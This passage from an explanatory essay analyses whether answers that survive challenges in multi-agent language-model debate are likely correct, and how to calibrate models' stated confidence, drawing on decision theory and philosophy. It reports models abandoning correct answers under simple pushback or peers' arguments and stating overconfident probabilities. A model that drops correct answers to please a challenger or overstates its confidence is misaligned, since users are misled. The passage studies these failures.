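| 2 of 6 | 33% | 47% | 54% |
| 3 of 6 | 50% | 64% | 70% |
| 4 of 6 | 67% | 78% | 83% |
| 5 of 6 | 83% | 90% | 92% |

SVR is 1 everywhere in the last two columns. An answer with this perfect record has a 26 percent chance of being right on one question and a 78 percent chance on another, and SVR-MAD would accept it in both cases. Requiring the answer to survive a third challenge raises its chance of being right, but much less than moving to an easier question does.

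The survival rates also vary between models. In *Are You Sure?* (2023), a simulated user questioned models' answers with remarks such as "I don't think so, are you sure?" Cohere's Command model kept 88.2 percent of its correct answers and 81.9 percent of its wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.08. GPT-3.5 Turbo kept 45.1 and 20.3 percent, a ratio of 2.22. Two Llama 2 models, Mistral 7B and Claude 1.3 had ratios between these. All these models are long out of date. Command's answers survived more often than GPT-3.5 Turbo's, but their survival was weaker evidence that they were correct. If an answer has a 50 percent probability of being correct and survives two independent challenges, that probability rises to 54 percent with Command's ratio and 83 percent with GPT-3.5 Turbo's.

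Right answers also do not always survive challenges better than wrong ones. *Beyond Answer Sharing* (2026) divides the chance that a wrong agent corrects its answer by the chance that a correct agent is talked out of its own. On AIME problems, this ratio was below 1 for two standard debate methods, so correct agents were more likely to switch to a wrong answer than wrong agents were to correct theirs. If wrong agents rarely moved from one wrong answer to another, an answer's survival in those debates was evidence against it. More targeted advice between the agents raised the ratio.

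### Strong and weak challenges

An answer that survives a challenge deserves more trust if a good challenge would usually have exposed a mistake. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) measured this by giving a model advice, either as a bare note or with a supporting argument, while the model could see its original answer.

| Advice | Right answers kept against wrong advice | Wrong answers kept against right advice | Likelihood ratio |
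|---|---|---|---|
| Bare note | 98.1% | 76.7% | 1.28 |
| With an argument | 79.5% | 28.6% | 2.78 |

On this measure, an answer's survival is more than twice as informative when challenges include arguments, mainly because true arguments correct so many wrong answers. SVR-MAD's agents read one another's reasoning, so the higher ratio may be closer to what the method can achieve. But in the experiment, a wrong answer always faced a correct challenger. In a real debate, the challenger may be wrong too, and this is most likely on hard questions.

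We can estimate how much this matters by applying the figures for arguments to six agents. Suppose two different challengers test an agent, and every challenger disagrees with the agent it challenges. Suppose also that a wrong argument leads agents to abandon wrong answers as often as it leads them to abandon right ones, 20.5 percent of the time.

| Agents that are right | A right answer survives both | A wrong answer survives both | Chance that a surviving answer is right |
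|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 6 | 63% | 47% | 21% |
| 4 of 6 | 63% | 14% | 90% |

If four agents are right, a wrong agent usually faces two correct challengers and gives way. If only one is right, 60 percent of wrong agents face two challengers who are also wrong, and survival shows little more than that neither challenger had a better argument. A hard question therefore lowers the posterior both by reducing the base rate of correct answers and by weakening the challenges. SVR doesn't reflect either effect.

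In Jiang and colleagues' hardest group, the agent ranked first by SVR did much better than 21 percent. Ranking first among six agents differs from surviving two challenges, so the figures needn't match. Their agents may also have been better at resisting wrong arguments. They worked on mathematics problems, where an agent can often check an objection by calculation, and they had far more room to do so than agents in many other debate experiments.

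How much room a model has to think can change whether an answer's survival is evidence that it is right. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that the length of the reply decides whether pushback leads a model to abandon right answers or to correct wrong ones. The researchers also tested whether both kinds of change come from one general readiness to give way. They trained a classifier on the model's internal activity to distinguish wrong answers it kept from wrong answers it corrected. On right answers, the classifier didn't improve on confidence alone in predicting which ones the model would abandon. This is mildly encouraging for SVR, since survival would be no evidence of correctness if it reflected only stubbornness. But the models were small, and the classifier may have missed a common signal.

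### Would the answer have survived anyway?

Jiang and colleagues compare survival with confidence, but not with the simplest alternative, asking the agent to reconsider without showing it a challenge. If right answers survive this reconsideration more often than wrong ones, some of SVR's success may not depend on the challengers.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) ran this kind of control for ordinary debates in *The Cost of Consensus*. Teams of ten copies of a model with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered difficult arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. In one condition, each copy read its peers' reasoning before revising its answer. In another, it got the same instructions and its own previous answer, but nothing from its peers. In a third, it read reasoning about unrelated problems, to test whether any extra text would have the same effect.

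Agents that reconsidered their answers on their own were at least as accurate as agents that debated, and debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. In the worst setting, peers' reasoning led agents to abandon 70 percent of the answers they had previously got right. If each challenge had a 70 percent chance of making a correct agent abandon its answer, the agent would survive two independent challenges only 9 percent of the time, and SVR-MAD would mostly fall back on its vote.

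Those models are far smaller than the two in Jiang and colleagues' experiments, and most of them had to be brief, so the result may not carry over. If it does, and the most accurate competitor used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as reconsidering alone, then SVR-MAD, with 61 percent fewer tokens than that competitor, would use 0.8 to 1.3 times as many as reconsidering alone. It would be a large improvement on other debates but use about as many tokens as no debate. To find out whether the challenges are worth having, one could calculate SVR from repeated reconsideration and see whether it ranks the agents equally well.

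### Questions without disagreement

Jiang and colleagues excluded questions on which all six agents agreed from the start, about a quarter of IMO-AnswerBench. This makes sense for comparing debate methods, because agents that agree have nothing to debate, but it also removes the cases in which every agent starts with the same false belief. The accuracy figures therefore apply to disputed questions, and we can't tell from them whether SVR-MAD would detect a shared hallucination. A method that relies on disagreement between agents would have no obvious way to detect one.

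The tests also don't focus on hallucinations in which a model invents a birthday or a reference. A wrong olympiad answer usually comes from a mistake in reasoning, which another agent can point out. A made-up date may have no reasoning behind it to check, so the challenger can only offer a different date.

The base rate has probably changed as well. Luong and colleagues measured 37.0 percent on IMO-AnswerBench for DeepSeek V3, a predecessor of the model in the SVR-MAD experiments, and 60.8 percent for the best open model they tested. By June 2026, the seven open models compared in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) scored between 68.3 and 93.0 percent without tools. A team of better models will have fewer questions on which only one agent is right. A perfect survival record on the same test may therefore mean something different than it did for the models of 2025, and finding out how different would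 require new measurements.

### The prior still decides who goes first

SVR replaces the prior signal after a debate, but that signal still determines which agents the program tests first. The order matters because the program stops at the first answer that passes.

Suppose one of six agents is right, all six answers differ, and the program accepts the first answer that survives two challenges. At the usual survival rates of 80 percent per challenge for a right answer and 60 percent for a wrong one, a right answer passes both challenges 64 percent of the time and a wrong one 36 percent. The program therefore accepts the right answer 64 percent of the time if it tests the correct agent first, but only 7 percent of the time if it tests that agent last, because one of the five wrong agents has usually passed already.

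The harm at this stage comes from a signal that ranks wrong agents above right ones, as at least one prior signal did on the hardest questions. The program could depend less on this ranking by testing one agent from every cluster before accepting anything, but the extra tests would reduce the savings.

### A ranking and stopping rule

SVR-MAD is more convincing for choosing among agents than for estimating a probability. All the agents are answering the same question, so the missing base rate is the same for each of them and doesn't affect their ranking. If right answers survive more often than wrong ones, an agent that has survived two challenges is a better choice than one that has failed two, whatever the actual probabilities are. In the hardest group, choosing this way was correct almost half the time, compared with 17 percent by chance.

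SVR-MAD also saves money by stopping early. *Where Reasoning Diverges* (2026), a later paper on debate, describes it as a way to cut the cost of debate by pruning agents and the links between them. A rule without a calibrated posterior can be good enough for that purpose, as long as someone has checked on similar questions that stopping early doesn't reduce accuracy.

The SVR can't rank accepted answers to different questions, for example to help a user decide which ones a person should check, because every answer accepted under the rule has an SVR of exactly 1. The debate records contain other clues, such as how the six answers were split at the start and how many agents failed before one passed. But a right answer that passed at the first attempt would still get the same score as a wrong one that passed after four other agents had failed.

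## Should a stated confidence be corrected before it is used as a prior?

SVR-MAD keeps an overconfident prior out of an agent's score by discarding it after the first debate. An alternative is to correct the prior and keep it. If a model is right 60 percent of the time when it states 95 percent confidence, the corrected prior would be 60 percent. Dawid describes this as a common suggestion for poorly calibrated forecasters, but argues that a forecaster who corrects his own forecasts this way contradicts himself. Other people can correct them without contradiction.

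### A forecaster who corrects himself

Suppose a forecaster gave a probability of 95 percent to each of 1,000 events, and only 600 of them happened. He is about to give 95 percent to the next one. One appealing argument for lowering that to about 60 percent is that the events are all alike to him and 60 percent of the earlier ones happened.

This argument works if he made all 1,000 forecasts before learning any of the results, because then 95 percent was his probability without the record and 60 percent is his probability with it. But Dawid's forecaster learns each result before he makes the next forecast. When he states 95 percent for the next event, he already knows about the 400 failures, so 95 and 60 percent would both be his probability for the same event on the same information. He would regard both 95 cents and 60 cents as a fair price for a bet that pays a dollar if the event happens,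 so anyone could sell him the bet for 95 cents and buy it back for 60.

The record can't change his mind because he treats the events as independent. If he gives 95 percent every time, whatever has happened so far, he is treating them like tosses of a coin whose bias he knows for certain, so he learns nothing about the next toss from earlier ones. If he had been unsure of the bias, his forecasts would have fallen gradually as the failures accumulated.

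Kadane made a similar point in his comment on Dawid's paper. The forecaster's distribution already specifies how he will respond to every possible record, so he has no reason to change anything now. But Kadane thought nobody could write out such a distribution, because it would have to cover all future data and discoveries. This weakens the objection in practice, because a real forecaster's numbers at best approximate a coherent distribution, and he can improve an approximation without contradicting himself.

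Dawid saw no problem with correcting a statistical system, such as a medical diagnosis program tuned on one group of patients and applied to others. Its makers can harmlessly modify or discard it if its predictions conflict with reality, because nobody thought it infallible. He wanted forecasters to be just as tentative about their own distributions, but warned that correcting those distributions might not improve the forecasts. For example, a forecaster who corrects his calibration over all days may still be miscalibrated on days that follow a rainy day.

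A language model is much more like the diagnosis program than like Dawid's forecaster. The people who use it aren't committed to its probabilities, so they can replace 95 percent with 60 percent without contradicting themselves. The model itself usually has no record of how its earlier answers turned out. If someone supplied one, it would be new information, and even the model could adjust its confidence coherently.

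### The stated confidence as data

Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978), in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, compare a person who states probabilities to a measuring instrument. Suppose a meteorologist in some cases gives a 2/3 probability of rain, and it rains on only half of those days. His forecasts are still useful, but anyone who relies on them should remember that "his 2/3 actually means 1/2".

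The probability a person states may differ from the coherent probability he would state if he could express his beliefs without error. An investigator can use the stated probability in two ways.

**The internal approach** estimates what the person really believes. For example, someone might give an event a probability of 60 percent and its opposite 30 percent, although the two should add up to 100. If both numbers are equally error-prone, the best estimate of their real probability for the event is about 65 percent.

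**The external approach** estimates whether the event will happen. The investigator starts with his own probability for the event and treats the stated number as evidence:

P(event | stated number) ∝ P(stated number | event) × P(event)

Someone who uses a person's stated probability as evidence needs to estimate how often that person would state this number if the event were going to happen, and how often if it weren't.

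The two approaches can give quite different results. In one of their examples, the investigator gives the event a probability of 50 percent. He expects the person's real log-odds to average 1 if the event is going to happen and −1 if it isn't, with a standard deviation of 1 in each case. He also expects the person to misstate those log-odds, with an error that has a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Stated probability | What the person really believes (internal) | Probability of the event (external) |
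|---|---|---|
| 67% | 66% | 75% |
| 82% | 80% | 92% |

The internal approach barely changes the numbers because it allows only for errors in stating them. The external approach raises them a lot because this person is underconfident, and such high numbers are much more common when the event is going to happen. Lindley and colleagues also describe an extreme case, a meteorologist who always says 60 percent when it is going to rain and 40 percent when it isn't. Someone who knows this should be certain it will rain when the meteorologist says 60 percent.

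We need the external approach for a debate prior because the prior should be the probability that the answer is correct, rather than the confidence the model would state if it expressed its confidence perfectly. Asking a model for its confidence ten times and averaging the replies may remove some noise, but if the model is consistently overconfident, the average will still be too high.

### The observer's formula

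Applied to a model's answer and a debate about it, the external approach gives

posterior odds = base odds × P(signal | correct) / P(signal | wrong) × P(outcome | correct, signal) / P(outcome | wrong, signal)

The signal is the confidence the model stated before the debate, and the outcome is whether it kept its answer. The base odds come from the base rate alone, without the signal.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 500 are correct and 500 are wrong. It states 95 percent confidence on 300 of the correct answers and 200 of the wrong ones, so that confidence is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, times as common among correct answers as among wrong ones. Seeing it raises the odds that an answer is correct from 1 to 1.5, a probability of 60 percent. If the model then keeps its answer after a challenge, and the likelihood ratio for keeping an answer is 4/3 among those stated at 95 percent, the odds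 rise to 2, a probability of 66.7 percent.

At face value, 95 percent means odds of 19 to 1. As evidence, the model's statement is worth only a factor of 1.5.

Counting also gives the calibrated prior of 60 percent, since 300 of the 500 answers at that confidence are correct. But separating the base rate from the signal is useful because the base rate may change. On a harder set of questions, where 20 percent of the answers are correct, the base odds are 0.25. A stated 95 percent then gives odds of 0.375, or a probability of 27 percent, and a survived challenge raises this to 33 percent. Someone who carried over the 60 percent from the easier questions would still arrive at 66.7 percent after the challenge.

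This shortcut assumes that the ratio of 1.5 stays the same on harder questions, which has to be checked. The ratio could even fall below 1. On the hardest questions in Jiang and colleagues' experiment, the agent ranked first by one prior signal was right less often than a randomly chosen agent. The ratio for the debate outcome may also change.

Platt scaling, which stretches and shifts a model's log-odds, is the same calculation under a particular assumption. Suppose the stated log-odds follow a bell curve for correct answers, with mean m₁, and another for wrong answers, with mean m₂, and that both curves have variance v. The formula from Lindley and colleagues then becomes

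corrected log-odds = ( (m₁ − m₂) / v ) × z + base log-odds − (m₁² − m₂²) / 2v

where z is the stated log-odds. The factor in front of z is the stretch, and everything after it is the shift. In the example with the underconfident person, the stretch is 2/1.25, or 1.6. If the variance were 4.25 instead, the person would be overconfident and the stretch would be 0.47, which reduces a stated 95 percent to 80 percent.

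The base rate affects only the shift. If the base rate falls from 50 to 20 percent and the two curves stay the same, one can keep the stretch and subtract 1.39 from every corrected log-odds. Temperature scaling has no shift, so it can't make this adjustment.

### When two opinions share their evidence

Sometimes the person using a model's answer also has an opinion about it, or several models each state a confidence. In *Combining Expert Judgments*, Morris (1977) proved that under his assumptions a decision maker should multiply their own prior probabilities by a calibrated expert's, then rescale the products to add up to 1. For a proposition that is either true or false, this means multiplying the odds. If the decision maker and the expert both give 60 percent, the combined odds are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, which is a probability of about 69 percent.

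*Mixing Expert Opinion* (Weatherson, 2021) gives an example in which two people who both say 60 percent should make someone else 69 percent confident. Carmen has an urn with 25 white and 25 black marbles. She secretly marks one, puts it in a jar with nine others drawn at random, and shows the jar to an expert. The expert counts six white marbles out of ten, so she says there is a 60 percent chance that the marked marble is white. Carmen then replaces the nine unmarked marbles with a fresh draw and shows the jar to a second expert, who also counts six white marbles.

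Each jar is separate evidence that the marked marble is white, so someone who hears both reports should be 69 percent confident. But if Carmen doesn't replace any marbles, the two experts have counted the same jar, so the second report adds nothing and the listener should be 60 percent confident. Both experts are perfectly calibrated in either case.

If she replaces only some of the marbles, the answer lies in between. Weatherson calculates the exact values, which rise almost in a straight line with the number of marbles replaced. As a rule of thumb, two opinions of 60 percent that share half their evidence should combine to about 65 percent.

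The result also depends on the base rate. If the experts' evidence is conditionally independent, Weatherson's general formula amounts to

combined odds = odds from one expert × odds from the other / base odds

The division is necessary because each expert's opinion already includes the base rate. Two opinions of 60 percent combine to 69 percent if the base rate is 50 percent, and to 77 percent if it is 40 percent. If the base rate is 60 percent, they combine to only 60 percent, because neither expert has found anything that favours the proposition.

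Morris also derived a multiplicative rule from axioms so that the decision maker would not have to assess a complicated likelihood function. Robert Clemen objected in *Calibration and the Aggregation of Probabilities* (1986) that the rule gives the decision maker no way to express how much his assessment and the expert's depend on each other. He argued that the decision maker has to calibrate the expert's information, and that doing this properly requires the assessment Morris wanted to avoid.

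Clemen's objection is serious for debates between copies of one model. Suppose six copies each state a calibrated 60 percent for the same answer, and the base rate is 50 percent. Multiplying their odds gives a probability of 92 percent, but if all six rely on the same half-remembered fact, the right figure is 60 percent. Correcting each copy's confidence separately doesn't help, because each is already calibrated.

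Averaging avoids this mistake, since the average of six opinions of 60 percent is 60 percent. But it would also give 60 percent for the two separately filled jars, where the correct answer is 69. *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating* (Genest and Schervish, 1985) shows that both methods can follow from Bayes' theorem. It derives a product formula for experts who are conditionally independent. It also derives a weighted average of the decision maker's own probability and the experts' probabilities, for cases where he has specified only what he expects their probabilities to be on average and requires his formula to meet a certain consistency condition. So the right Bayesian rule for combining opinions depends on what one believes about the people who hold them.

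### Calibrated for whom?

If the value of a stated confidence depends on what else the user knows, the same number may need correcting for one user and not for another. Simon French goes further in *Calibration and the Expert Problem* (1986), suggesting that neither calibration nor refinement (the part of the Brier score that reflects how well forecasts separate true claims from false ones) can usefully be defined without reference to the decision maker.

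The earlier birthday example shows why this is plausible. The model's stated 80 percent is a calibrated prior for a program that receives only that number, but it is 15 points too high for a user who can see that the question is about an obscure person.

Suppose the developers improve the model so that its stated confidence is 95 percent for famous people and 65 percent for obscure ones, matching its accuracy in each group. The program benefits because it can now tell the two groups apart, but the user who already knew who was obscure learns nothing from the number. If she multiplied her own odds for an obscure person by the model's, she would go from 65 to 78 percent without any new evidence.

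A model's calibration on a set of questions, as defined earlier, is still meaningful, because the frequencies are the same for everyone. French's point matters when someone uses those frequencies as a prior. That person should base the correction on answers that look the same to them as the one at hand.

### Should a reasoner match its confidence to its reliability?

Philosophers have discussed a similar problem for people who doubt their own judgement. *Epistemic Self-Doubt*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a witness who is confident that the murderer is number three in a line-up. She then learns that eyewitnesses are generally overconfident, especially if they were under stress. It seems she should doubt her identification, but it is not obvious how research on eyewitnesses in general could justify discarding what she saw.

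One proposal is that a miscalibrated person should condition on her own calibration curve. According to *Notes to Epistemic Self-Doubt*, this determines her corrected confidence uniquely. The kind of mistake she may have made matters when she estimates the curve, but after that she doesn't need to know why she is miscalibrated. The same is true when someone corrects a language model's confidence. If the curve corrects 95 percent to 60 percent, that correction applies whether the overconfidence comes from the model's post-training or from the prompt, as long as the curve fits the case.

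White (2009), in *On treating oneself and others as thermometers*, asks whether people should treat their own beliefs like instrument readings. We treat other people's beliefs this way when we take them as more or less reliable signs of the facts. If a thermometer that is right half the time reads 53 degrees, and we have no other evidence, we should be 50 percent confident that it is 53 degrees. It would be absurd to accept the reading and then conclude that the thermometer must be right this time because its reading matches the temperature.

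The corresponding rule for people is that someone who concludes that a claim is true should be as confident in it as she expected, beforehand, to be reliable on such questions. If she thought she was equally likely to be 90 percent or 50 percent reliable, her confidence should be 70 percent. White discusses this rule without fully endorsing it.

Schoenfield (2015), in *A Dilemma for Calibrationism*, sets out the view with a case that comes from Adam Elga. A pilot calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Ground control then warns her that she may be suffering from hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs reasoning, and that pilots at her altitude get such calculations right only half the time. Many people think she should now be only 50 percent confident that she has enough fuel. This takes two principles:

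1. **Bridge.** Her confidence should equal her expected reliability.
2. **Independence.** She must estimate her reliability without relying on the calculation in question.

Without Independence, the pilot could reply that since she has enough fuel and calculated that she does, this must be one of the times hypoxic pilots get it right.

However, the pilot's calculation may have been correct. Schoenfield (2016) describes a version in which the dials, gauges and maps support 99 percent confidence, while calibrationists say that her total evidence supports only 50 percent. The warning is a reason to doubt her reasoning, but it isn't evidence that the tank is too empty. Critics therefore ask why she should disregard all the evidence from the gauges. David Christensen, whom Schoenfield quotes in the earlier paper, accepts that a person in such a situation may have conclusive evidence for her answer,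 but he thinks she must still "bracket" that evidence to some extent, because confidence would be highly irrational when she knows that a drug may have impaired her.

Refusing to bracket can lead a reasoner to dismiss evidence of its own unreliability. In *Respecting All The Evidence*, Sliwa and Horowitz imagine an anaesthetist, Anton, who works out that dose B is right for a patient. A hospital chef then tells Anton he has eaten mushrooms that make doctors only 60 percent reliable at this task. The chef is mistaken, but Anton has no reason to suspect this. Suppose Anton stays highly confident in each dose he calculates while also believing that he is only 60 percent reliable. After many patients, he could conclude that he got nearly all the doses right, and so that the mushrooms never affected him, without independently checking any dose. A language model could make the same mistake if it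 judged its reliability by reviewing its own answers without an answer key.

### What should the corrected confidence apply to?

Sliwa and Horowitz also object to the simple rule that White discusses. In their example, Anton's colleague Anna examines the same medical evidence, misreads it and concludes that dose A is right. She gets the same warning about mushrooms. By this rule, Anton should be 60 percent confident in B and Anna 60 percent confident in A, and both would count as fully rational. The rule therefore doesn't reflect that only Anton read the evidence correctly.

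They propose that both doctors should be 60 percent confident in B, because that is the dose the medical evidence supports. Schoenfield argues that neither version works. Her argument against matching one's confidence in one's own judgement to one's reliability runs as follows:

1. If someone is highly confident in her judgement and follows the rule, her expected reliability must be high.
2. If her expected reliability is high, the rule counts high confidence in her judgement as rational.
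3. So anyone who is highly confident and follows the rule is rational, whatever she has concluded and whatever her evidence was.

For example, someone with an excellent record in simple reasoning about coins sees a coin land heads 100 times and concludes that the next toss will be tails. Under the rule, she may be very confident of tails. Schoenfield considers some exceptions, such as people who have no positive reason to think they are reliable, but thinks they are too rare to save the rule.

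Schoenfield's main counterexample to the alternative is a person whose judgements about the weather are almost always wrong. The person judges that it will be sunny, but an oracle tells her that she is unreliable and that the meteorological evidence supports rain. If she applies her expected reliability, which is close to zero, to what the evidence supports, she should give rain a probability close to zero and believe it will be sunny, despite knowing that the evidence supports rain. Schoenfield also finds it odd to apply the number this way, since it measures how often the person's judgements are right, not how often the evidence is.

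In another of her examples, a parent could correct the same error twice. He is 80 percent confident that his child will win a dance competition, then learns that he always overrates his children by 20 points. He infers that his evidence supports 60 percent. If he then subtracts another 20 points, he ends up at 40 percent.

The same thing can happen with a language model that already discounts its own confidence. Kumaran and colleagues' correction for Gemma 3 12B lowers a raw confidence of 96.4 percent to 73.1 percent. If the model had already made this adjustment before stating its confidence, applying it again would lower 73.1 percent to 57.5 percent. One therefore has to fit the correction to the exact number used in the calculation, and refit it if the model or the prompt changes.

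Schoenfield suggests treating calibrationism as a principle of reasoning rather than a theory of which beliefs the evidence supports. A person who has reached a conclusion but has reason to doubt herself can then adjust her confidence to match her track record. This is useful even if it doesn't make a bad inference rational.

Software that manages a debate can only correct the confidence in the answer the model actually gave. To apply the version Sliwa and Horowitz propose, it would have to know which answer the evidence supports, and then it would hardly need the model's confidence. The correction is meant to estimate how often the model's answers are correct, and it doesn't make badly reasoned ones rational. The thermometer comparison also fits such software better than it fits a person. As Schoenfield notes, the comparison requires the reading to be the only evidence one has, which is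 true of a program that receives an answer and a number but not of a pilot who has seen the fuel gauge.

### The base-rate objection

In *The Fallacy of Calibrationism*, Isaacs (2021) argues that calibrationism, the view that confidence should match reliability, rests on the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of ignoring how common something is when interpreting evidence for it. He concludes that the view can't be correct, even if it seems intuitive.

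An invented version of the fuel example shows how the fallacy can arise. Suppose 90 percent of pilots on this route have enough fuel, and that a pilot's calculation is equally likely to be right whether or not she has enough.

| Reliability of the calculation | Has enough fuel, if she concludes that she does | Doesn't have enough, if she concludes that she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 10% |
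| 60% | 93% | 14% |
| 80% | 97% | 31% |

The reasoning behind the middle row is as follows.

1. The odds that the pilot has enough fuel are 9 to 1 before she calculates anything.
2. At 60 percent reliability, she is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, times as likely to conclude that she has enough fuel if she does as if she doesn't.
3. If she reaches that conclusion, the odds rise to 13.5 to 1, or 93 percent. If she reaches the opposite one, they fall to 6 to 1, so the probability that she lacks fuel is only 14 percent.
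4. Calibrationism, applied with the overall reliability, would make her 60 percent confident in either conclusion.

Such pilots' conclusions are correct 60 percent of the time, but this figure averages two very different groups and is the wrong confidence for both. If the calculation is 50 percent reliable, it gives the pilot no evidence, so she should stay at her initial 90 percent confidence rather than move to 50.

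A defender of White's rule could reply that expected reliability should mean reliability given the conclusion reached. As Sliwa and Horowitz formulate the thought behind the rule, one's confidence after seeing a process's result should equal the process's expected reliability given that result. By that standard, the pilot should be 93 percent confident if she concludes that she has enough fuel, and she commits no fallacy. But she now needs the base rate as well as her reliability, which makes the rule much like the observer's formula before a debate.

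The reply doesn't fully settle the case. Independence requires the pilot to set aside her calculation, and perhaps the gauge readings behind it, but it is less clear whether she must also set aside what she knows about fuel on other flights. If she must, it may be reasonable to start from even odds, which again gives 50 percent. Otherwise, she should return to 90 percent after the warning.

The problem is easier to avoid with language models because one can count how often each answer is correct. If 90 percent of the correct answers in a set of yes-or-no questions are "yes", a model that is right 60 percent of the time may be far more reliable when it answers "yes" than when it answers "no". Anyone correcting the model's confidence should therefore check its "yes" and "no" answers separately.

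## Which corrections have worked in debates between language models?

Researchers have tried at least six kinds of correction, and most improved accuracy, the ranking of answers or calibration on questions like those used for fitting. A correction may still fail on other questions. Only one of these experiments measured calibration on a new kind of question, and the confidence there was far too high. Replacing a model's stated confidence with its actual success rate is easy to justify, but it doesn't necessarily make a debate more accurate.

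All six corrections need some answers with known results, but otherwise their requirements differ.

| Correction | Use of the labelled answers | Token probabilities | Extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling each model's confidence | Fitting the rescaling | Optional | None |
| Training models to state and use confidence | Rewarding the model | Not needed | The language model itself |
| Combining confidences from before and after debate | Fitting thresholds and a discount | Optional | None |
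| Calculating Bayes' rule outside the model | Choosing an exponent | Not needed | None |
| Supplying a prior for each setting | Training, and estimating the prior | Not needed | Small helper models |
| Bounding the error rate | Setting a threshold | Depends on the score | None |

### Rescaling each model's confidence

Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, built a debate system called ConfMAD, in which two models give each answer a confidence score from 0 to 100. The score is either stated by the model or based on the typical probability of the tokens in its final answer. Each model sees the other's score and is prompted to pay special attention to it. After two rounds of debate, the system chooses the more confident model's answer. Before the debates, Lin and Hooi fit a correction to the scores, such as Platt scaling, using a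 separate sample of questions from the same test.

OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Microsoft's Phi-4 debated questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They got 80.5 percent right without confidence scores and 80.1 percent with raw token confidence, so the raw scores didn't help. With Platt scaling, they got 83.5 percent right.

Rescaling one model's confidence doesn't normally change the ranking of its own answers, but rescaling two models differently can change which of them looks more confident. Suppose one model is right 70 percent of the time when its score is 95, and the other is right 80 percent of the time when its score is 90. Correcting the scores to match these accuracies gives the second model the higher score. Lin and Hooi counted how often the correct model had the higher score when two models disagreed and their scores differed.

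| Correct model had the higher score | Raw confidence | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|
| First answers | 129 of 212 (61%) | 263 of 394 (67%) |
| After one round of debate | 27 of 99 (27%) | 100 of 174 (57%) |

When the models still disagreed after a round, the wrong one usually had the higher raw confidence score. The corrected scores also differed between models in many more cases, probably because raw scores often tied.

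The correction therefore improved accuracy by better ranking one model against the other. This doesn't show that the corrected confidence scores were calibrated. Lin and Hooi also fitted the correction only to first answers, although a debate can change how often answers given with a particular confidence are correct.

The MMLU result is one of Lin and Hooi's best. Across eight combinations of test and partner model, Platt scaling raised accuracy by an average of 1.6 points with token confidence and 1.2 points with stated confidence. On a test of long calculations, Phi-4 alone got 76.0 percent right, more than in any of its debates. Lin and Hooi list as an open question whether a correction fitted on one test works on another.

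Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026) tested their own version of ConfMAD with pairs of open models in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*. On MMLU, both ConfMAD and ordinary debate without confidence scores did about 4 points better than the better single model. On four other tests, covering reading comprehension, judging people's stances and detecting hate speech, both kinds of debate did 3 to 8 points worse than the single model.

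### Training models to state and use confidence

Instead of correcting a model's numbers afterwards, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, trained models to state better ones. In their debates, five copies of a model exchange answers and confidence scores. Reinforcement learning rewards each stated confidence in proportion to

z × log w + (1 − z) × log(1 − w)

where w is the confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer is right with probability p, the average reward is highest at w = p. For an answer that is right 60 percent of the time, stating 60 percent earns −0.67 on average and stating 95 percent earns −1.23. The model also gets a reward for being correct after it reads the other agents' answers and confidences, which should teach it how far to trust them.

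Zhu and colleagues explain why this should help by changing the theory in *Debate or Vote*, where every answer counts equally. In their version,

new weight on an answer = old weight + total confidence of the agents that gave it

In the earlier example, each agent starts with a weight of 6 on the correct answer and 4 on the wrong one, and three of the five agents answer correctly. Counting each answer equally left the probability of a correct answer at 60 percent. If each answer is instead weighted by confidence, and the correct agents are 80 percent confident and the wrong ones 50 percent, the weights become 8.4 and 5 and the probability rises to 63 percent. If the correct agents are 50 percent confident and the wrong ones 80 percent, the probability falls to 57 percent.

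Zhu and colleagues prove that debate improves accuracy on average in this model if more confident answers are more likely to be correct. Confidence therefore has to rank answers well, but it doesn't have to be calibrated. It must also distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. If all five agents are sure on easy questions and unsure on hard ones, their confidence ranks questions by difficulty but gives every answer to a given question equal weight, so debate doesn't improve accuracy.

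The researchers trained two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, on four sets of questions and also tested them on two new ones, GPQA (graduate-level science) and ARC-Challenge (school science). One control used the same kind of training without the reward for confidence. For both trained versions in this table, the system draws ten answers and starts from five chosen to include as many different ones as possible.

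| Accuracy on new tests | Qwen, GPQA | Qwen, ARC | Llama, GPQA | Llama, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 33.5% | 88.0% | 29.0% | 83.2% |
| Ordinary debate | 33.9% | 88.2% | 31.6% | 80.2% |
| Trained without confidence reward | 35.3% | 88.9% | 35.0% | 83.2% |
| Trained with confidence reward | 36.1% | 89.0% | 35.2% | 85.4% |

Training carried over to both new tests, but the confidence reward added less than one point in three of the four cases. The version with the reward but without the diverse start did better on ARC, at 91.1 and 88.2 percent, though it had no matching control. All these figures measure accuracy, so they don't show whether answers with a confidence score of 8 out of 10 were right 80 percent of the time on the new questions.

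Choosing diverse answers to start the debate also changes the prior. If eight of ten samples give the right answer and the other two give different wrong answers, the five chosen answers will include both wrong ones. The share of correct answers then falls from 80 to 60 percent, and a prior calibrated on ordinary samples would be too high.

### Combining confidence from before and after the debate

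A debate between two models produces up to four confidences, one from each model before the debate and one from each afterwards. Elahi and colleagues proposed a method that combines them into a single confidence for the final answer.

1. Fit a correction to each confidence, using questions with known answers.
2. Keep each agent's first answer unless the debate raised the log-odds of its confidence by more than a fitted threshold. Otherwise, use its new answer and confidence.
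3. Combine the two remaining confidences, whose log-odds are ℓ₁ and ℓ₂.

If the agents agree,

combined log-odds = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂

If they disagree, the system chooses the more confident agent's answer and reports

combined log-odds = | ℓ₁ − ℓ₂ |

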